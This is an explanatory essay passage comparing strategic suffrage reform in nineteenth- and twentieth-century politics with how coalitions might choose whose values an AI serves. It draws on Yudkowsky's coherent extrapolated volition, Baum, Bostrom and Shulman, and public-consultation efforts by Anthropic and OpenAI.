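Few reforms match every entry in a single row of the table. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves describe the British reforms of the 1860s as an endgame, in which both parties thought popular pressure had made reform inevitable and each tried to shape it. They use this to argue that party competition did not cause the reforms, but on their account the parties still determined much of what the law contained.

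Suppose a governing party values the existing franchise at 10, a reform on its own terms at 7, and a reform on its rival's terms at 3. In quiet times it does nothing. If unrest makes the existing franchise risky enough to be worth only 5, the party prefers its own reform, and has a reason to hurry in case its rival takes office first. Unrest prompts the party to act, but it chooses the terms of the reform by partisan calculation. If this is common, reforms should tend to follow unrest, and their terms should depend on which party is in office.

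In Sweden, for example, a Liberal government fell in 1906 after failing to pass universal male suffrage. After strikes and demonstrations for reform, a Conservative government passed male suffrage for one chamber of parliament in 1907, but protected its control of the other with extra votes and a taxpaying qualification. The Conservatives gave way on full democracy only in late 1918, when Germany was in revolution and they feared that protests in Sweden would lead to revolution there too.

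Britain in 1867 was similar. The Reform League's demonstrations made reform hard to put off, while Parliament settled most of the terms. Party competition alone had not been enough. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, Derby and the Liberal prime minister Lord Palmerston had colluded between 1859 and 1865 to keep the question of suffrage out of Parliament.

Some reforms fall outside this pattern. Chile's Conservatives pursued reform in 1874 without much pressure from the poor, so party politics has to explain the timing as well as the terms. In Paris in 1848, pressure from the workers who had put the republicans in power determined both, and the republican leaders reluctantly gave every man the vote. Parties probably have the most control over a reform when unrest makes delay risky but isn't serious enough to bring down the government.

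## Would coalitions choose whose values an AI serves in the same way?

Anyone who builds an AI system to serve a group of people has to decide who belongs to the group. The values or preferences the system is built to serve are its value target. If the target combines many people's values, adding or removing people can change what the system does, much as a wider franchise can change a tax rate. A government or company might therefore want to include people whose values would help its cause and leave others out.

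Nobody has yet fought over whose values an AI should serve the way parties fought over who could vote, so any answer must rest largely on inference from the history of suffrage reform.

### Whose wishes count in Yudkowsky's proposal

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal for such a target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted an extremely capable AI to act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought better, which he called their coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

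Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. A CEV system would estimate the volitions of a whole population, including how people would influence one another as they learned, and act where those volitions largely agreed. The set of beings it starts from is called the extrapolation base.

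Yudkowsky would base the AI's values on humankind as it exists when the system starts. He argued that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he wanted to give people no motive to fight over the starting point. He imagined asking someone what the AI should do, but deleting the adviser's own name before reading the answer, so that the adviser couldn't ask to be given the world and would have to recommend a general policy. He also imagined al-Qaeda programmers building the AI and wondering what they would want an American atheist to do in their place. They couldn't expect the atheist to include only Muslims, so their best advice would be to include everyone. Yudkowsky thought each side should follow the advice it would give the other.

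If an AI gives everyone equal weight no matter who builds it, a group can't get a larger share by building it first. But the group could still gain by changing who counts as everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point in *Superintelligence* (2014), which treats the extrapolation base (the people whose values are counted) as a setting that CEV leaves open. He expects that a selfish group or nation could find respectable reasons for excluding others. It might argue that whoever paid for the AI has earned the result. Bostrom answers that the project would expose everyone to a vast risk, so everyone is owed a stake. The group might also argue that much of humanity has evil preferences. Bostrom takes this worry more seriously, but suspects that the people quickest to exclude others may be among the worst.

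Someone has to decide whose values count before an AI system can consult anyone. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this decision standing and separates it from measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum argues that designers can't leave these three decisions to the AI, because its answer would depend on whom it consulted and how. The franchise has the same problem, since men had to vote on whether women could vote.

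The group whose values count can change later. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolated majority to decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, but he admitted that it might also shrink the group. If 80 percent of humanity formed one bloc and 20 percent another, he thought there was "a real possibility" that the larger bloc would disenfranchise the smaller. He did not want programmers to rule this out in advance, because they would then be taking over the decision. As in Jack and Lagunoff's model, each electorate would choose the next, so anyone choosing the first would have to consider whom it might admit or expel.

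### Who could forecast, gain and decide

McConnaughy's three conditions for strategic enfranchisement (information, incentive and capacity) describe parties, and nobody has tested them on AI developers. A developer would presumably find some of them easier to meet than a party did.

The largest difference is probably how much agreement the decision requires. In 1869 the Republicans needed two-thirds of Congress and 28 states to add the Fifteenth Amendment to the Constitution. A company that trains its own AI can choose whose values it serves in a meeting, unless its staff, its investors or a government stop it. The people it leaves out have no vote and may not know about the decision.

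The incentive could also be stronger than it is for political parties. A party that loses an election can usually try again, whereas Yudkowsky expected a moment when the programmers would set the AI irrevocably in motion. A coalition that expected its values to lose after that moment would have a strong reason to choose beforehand whose values the AI would serve. But a mistake would also be permanent, so a coalition that was unsure about a group might prefer to exclude it.

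Designers could also easily disguise a self-interested choice as a principled one. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists giving standing only to allies as one way to rig such a system. But several rules for standing are ethically defensible, so a designer can instead work out which of them gives the desired result and defend it on principle. Baum compares this with the American parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia, which match their electoral interests, as their positions on Alaska and Hawaii once did.

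A comment on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives an imagined example of such a dispute. Alice wants equal weight for every living person. Carol, who is rich, wants people weighted by their current influence, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count people in future generations. Carol and Evelyn may believe what they say. As with Norway's income test, the fact that a rule suits its author is weak evidence of why the author chose it. A self-interested motive also doesn't make a rule bad. Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include the women's suffrage movement, and counts it as good manipulation because it improved the rule about who had standing.

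A programmer could also leave the members alone and try one definition of humanity's volition after another until the result was pleasing, which Yudkowsky called gerrymandering. He would allow about three tries. Choosing freely among *n* results gives a programmer log₂ *n* bits of influence, where one bit is the power to choose between two outcomes, so three tries give about 1.6 bits and sixteen give 4.

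Arbital describes a possible safeguard based on the extrapolated volition of the people who build the system, weighted by how much each contributed. If 90 percent of humanity, even after extrapolation, would be happy to own artificial people as slaves, the builders' extrapolated volition could reject that result. The system would then try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wills that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power.

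Under this scheme the contributors could accept or reject the result but not amend it, and the system would disregard any hope they had of getting better terms by refusing. That restriction seems well aimed, because a contributor with a veto might otherwise do what Salisbury did in 1884, when he used the power to reject the franchise bill as leverage in bargaining over boundaries. But the contributors would still have a veto that nobody else had.

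### Majority rule and near-unanimity

The value of a new member depends on how much agreement the system needs before it acts. In an imaginary group of 100 members, for example, a coalition of 45 might want the AI to carry out a plan that the other 55 object to.

Under majority rule the coalition loses by 45 votes to 55. If it can admit 15 allies, it wins by 60 to 55. It still wins by 58 to 57 if two of the 15 turn out to be opponents, but loses by a single vote if three do. It can't pass the change with its own 45 votes, so it needs six members from the other side or some power that doesn't depend on votes, such as control of the company that writes the rules.

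Now suppose the AI acts only if at least 95 percent of members agree. The 15 allies would barely help, because 60 out of 115 is only 52 percent. The coalition would have to admit 1,000 allies to reduce the 55 objectors to 5 percent of the group.

A coalition under this rule would be more likely to act if it were already close to winning. If 92 members support a plan and 8 object, the coalition could admit 60 allies, raising support to 152 out of 160, or expel four objectors, leaving 92 out of 96 in favour.

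| Starting position | Agreement needed | Allies it would have to admit | Or objectors it would have to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 for, 55 against | More than half | 11 | 11 |
| 45 for, 55 against | 95 percent | 1,000 | 53 |
| 92 for, 8 against | 95 percent | 60 | 4 |

Newcomers are also riskier under near-unanimity. A plan that 96 of 100 members support will pass. If 15 people join, of whom 13 support it and 2 object, support falls to 109 out of 115, just under 95 percent, and the plan fails. The same 13 out of 15 were enough to win the majority vote.

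Anyone who wants the AI to do nothing has the opposite incentive. Opponents of that plan could defeat it by admitting just two more people who object. Near-unanimity therefore still leaves people tempted to recruit, especially those who want to block things.

In his original rules, Yudkowsky wrote that it should be "easier to counter coherence than to create coherence". He wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a specific future. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of people's preferences as well as their numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Within two days he worried that if the system needed near-unanimity to change its own rules, people might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He decided that a strong enough win might have to be able to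 rewrite the starting rules, and treated the difference between the two thresholds as optional.

Bostrom worries that if the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority within the group whose values it serves could block protection for animals or digital minds outside that group. Belgium's two-thirds rule worked much like this for women, because parties that feared women's votes could block their suffrage with just over a third of the seats. Arbital gives more reason for hope about animals. With such a capable AI, most people would gain little from hurting them, so a few people who cared a great deal about protecting them could prevail if the AI took strength of feeling into account.

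But giving people bargaining power can create another reason to exclude some of them. Suppose members negotiate, and if they fail to agree, the system picks one of them at random to decide everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out, in a criticism that Yudkowsky accepted in 2023, that this gives great power to people who sincerely want to harm the rest. Say that 1 percent of members would create a future worth −100 to the others, while anyone else would create one worth 1. For those others, the expected value of the random choice is

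0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01.

They would do better to accept a deal worth nothing, so the 1 percent could demand almost everything. Leaving such people out might be prudent, but a coalition that wanted to exclude its rivals could describe them the same way.

### Foreigners, children and future people

Foreigners are probably the outsiders whose preferences are easiest to predict, since researchers can survey them. A national government that controlled an AI project would answer only to voters at home, so it would have little electoral reason to include foreigners.

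A government building an AI might have a military reason to include outsiders' values. Baum imagines two countries, one that invests in AI and one that invests in weapons. The first builds an AI to serve the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, so that only its own people's values remain. The example is extreme, but a milder threat could make a government share power with people it would rather leave out, as the threat of revolution does in Acemoglu and Robinson's account. The outsiders would need some way to check that the government had kept its promise to include them.

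Age is easy to exploit because opinions differ between generations. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. A coalition that disliked this could exclude children as too immature, and many people would find that reasonable. Arbital includes young children and uncontacted tribes, mainly because ignoring living people who are powerless would be unfair, and partly because their relatives might take offence. The second reason resembles programmatic enfranchisement, since the pressure comes from people whose values already count.

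Future people can't answer a survey, so someone has to speak for them, and Baum points out that they could vastly outnumber the living. Suppose a group has 100 living members and adds 900 future people, whose votes it entrusts to ten of the living. Those ten now control 910 of the 1,000 votes. A coalition could therefore support standing for future people because it expected to choose their representatives. Although the argument for this would sound much more generous than the argument for Belgium's plural voting, the effect would be similar.

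Some candidates for standing may never exist unless they already have it. Baum mentions a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of technologies for enhancing human abilities. An AI that served only today's humans might prevent enhanced "posthumans" from coming into being, so they could never object to being excluded.

### Animals and copied minds

Arbital leaves animals out of the base partly to avoid mistakes. If people would decide on reflection that animals deserve a say, people's extrapolated volitions can give animals one later, but including animals from the start might be hard to undo. Animals might also have preferences that humans would regret having counted.

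Another reason for excluding some beings is openly political. Nonhuman mammals do not sponsor the project and can't get angry about being left out. Beings on other planets "aren't here to protest and withdraw political support", and the late physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". The argument is meant to find a boundary that people can agree on without conflict, and it may well do that. But a group's inability to cause trouble is a poor guide to whether it deserves a say, as the long exclusion of women and poor men suggests. Excluded beings would have to rely on sympathetic members of the included group.

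Digital minds are AI systems or simulated people that might have a claim to moral status. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that such minds may differ from humans in ways that make it inappropriate to simply apply current human norms to them. One vote each is such a norm. Shulman and Bostrom, who also wrote *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, have raised the problem that someone could copy minds to gain influence.

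If 60 people oppose a plan and 40 support it, the supporters could win by making 21 copies of a digital mind that agrees with them. A party in 1867 could not choose the views of the working men it enfranchised, but this coalition could create voters who shared its own. It would also know much more about how they would vote, because it could test the original mind before copying it. Baum suggests that designers might infer an AI's values from its source code, though the code could be large and complex.

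The advantage might not last. Baum warns that if all the copies have the same weakness, a single attack could change the values of every one. An opponent who captured the 21 copies would turn a 61–60 victory into an 81–40 defeat.

One answer is to make all copies of a mind share a single vote. Someone would then have to decide how different two minds must become before they count separately, and a coalition could try to influence that rule too. Refusing a vote to every digital mind would be simpler. Baum compares this with apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the black majority the vote, and argues that the danger of being outvoted does not by itself justify excluding anyone. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the dilemma by never building AIs that deserve standing, but Baum notes that this might mean giving up some of the most capable and useful ones.

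Weighing members' interests instead of counting members would not necessarily solve the problem. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If a system gave more weight to members who stood to gain more, one such mind might outweigh many people without being copied.

### Forecasting an extrapolated vote

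Parties that enfranchised a group were guessing how people would vote within a few years. A coalition choosing an extrapolation base would have to guess what people would want after learning and thinking far more than anyone ever has.

If nobody can tell whom a group would help, nobody has a partisan reason to include or exclude it. This may be the best reason to expect CEV to escape partisan calculation. Yudkowsky thought it useless to argue about whether extrapolated volition would favour Democrats or Republicans. He announced that anyone on his mailing list would have to donate $10 to his institute for 48 hours of speculating about what a CEV system would do. Arbital compares CEV to a scientific method. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how to measure it, particularly before they see the result.

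But uncertainty only helps if people feel uncertain. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who both accept CEV because each is sure that everyone else would come to share their views after enough learning and reflection. They can't both be right. Someone equally sure that a rival group would never change its views might want to exclude it. Mistaken forecasts influenced franchise laws, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't also influence the choice of whose values an AI serves.

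High stakes make even a weak forecast worth acting on. Suppose a coalition values its preferred future at 1,000 and the goodwill it would lose by excluding a group at 1. Exclusion is worthwhile if the coalition believes it raises the chance of getting that future by more than 0.1 percentage points. Even a very unsure coalition would therefore have an incentive to exclude the group, unless it had almost no view about which way the group leaned.

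A coalition might also be able to check the result before the AI acted on it. Yudkowsky thought an AI could perhaps predict with 99 percent confidence that between 78 and 82 percent of humanity would agree on something, even if it couldn't predict individuals well. He considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the result, with the power only to stop the AI. A coalition that could also change whose values were included and run the system again would not need a forecast. Looking could lead people to reject a good result, however. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who might have overruled their own CEV because they were horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle. But if nobody looked, a technical mistake could go unnoticed until it was too late.

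Today's systems are easier to predict than coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because developers who ask for public input collect people's current opinions, which pollsters already measure by country, age and party. If partisan calculation affects whose values an AI serves, it should be easier to find in today's systems.

### Public consultation and government orders

There is little sign of this so far. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic used public input to help train a language model. It starts from the view that developers should not be the only people who decide how such models behave. The first stage of the method is to identify a target population, so the developer still decides whom to ask. Anthropic consulted about 1,000 American adults, so most of the world had no say. It may have chosen Americans for convenience, and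 there is no public evidence that it chose them because of how it expected them to answer.

OpenAI has sought broader input on the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people as a step towards this. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the guide. OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed.

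OpenAI says it consulted the public because no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that public feedback helps keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. A company may also want credit for consulting people, as parties wanted credit for reform, but that would be a reason to hold a survey, not to favour particular respondents. Most people surveyed agreed with OpenAI, but this doesn't show that it picked people who would. Better evidence would be a document from before the survey that predicted how different groups would answer and recommended including some of them for that reason.

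These exercises also fall far short of enfranchisement, because the respondents gave opinions and the company decided what to do with them. A coalition has much less reason to manipulate the membership of a group whose advice it can ignore.

The American government has intervened more directly. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It listed diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it was meant to exclude. The order was plainly political, but it did not involve choosing members for a value target or predicting whom new members would support. A government that can specify how a model should behave does not need to select people who would ask for that behaviour. Parties in a legislature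 have usually needed voters to get the policies they want, so this difference is probably the most important way the franchise could be a misleading guide.

In some American states, legislators elected by human voters have passed or proposed laws on the status of AI systems. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient. The Idaho and Utah laws also cover animals and inanimate objects, so fear of how AI systems would vote does not easily explain them. The Ohio bill would hold people responsible for harm that AI systems cause, which suggests a concern with liability.

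Legal personhood is different from being included among those whose values an AI serves. A corporation is a legal person but has no vote, and an AI's designers could count the preferences of an animal that can't own property or sue. A ban on AI personhood would make it harder to turn copied minds into voters, but expected votes do not appear to be a documented motive for any of these laws.
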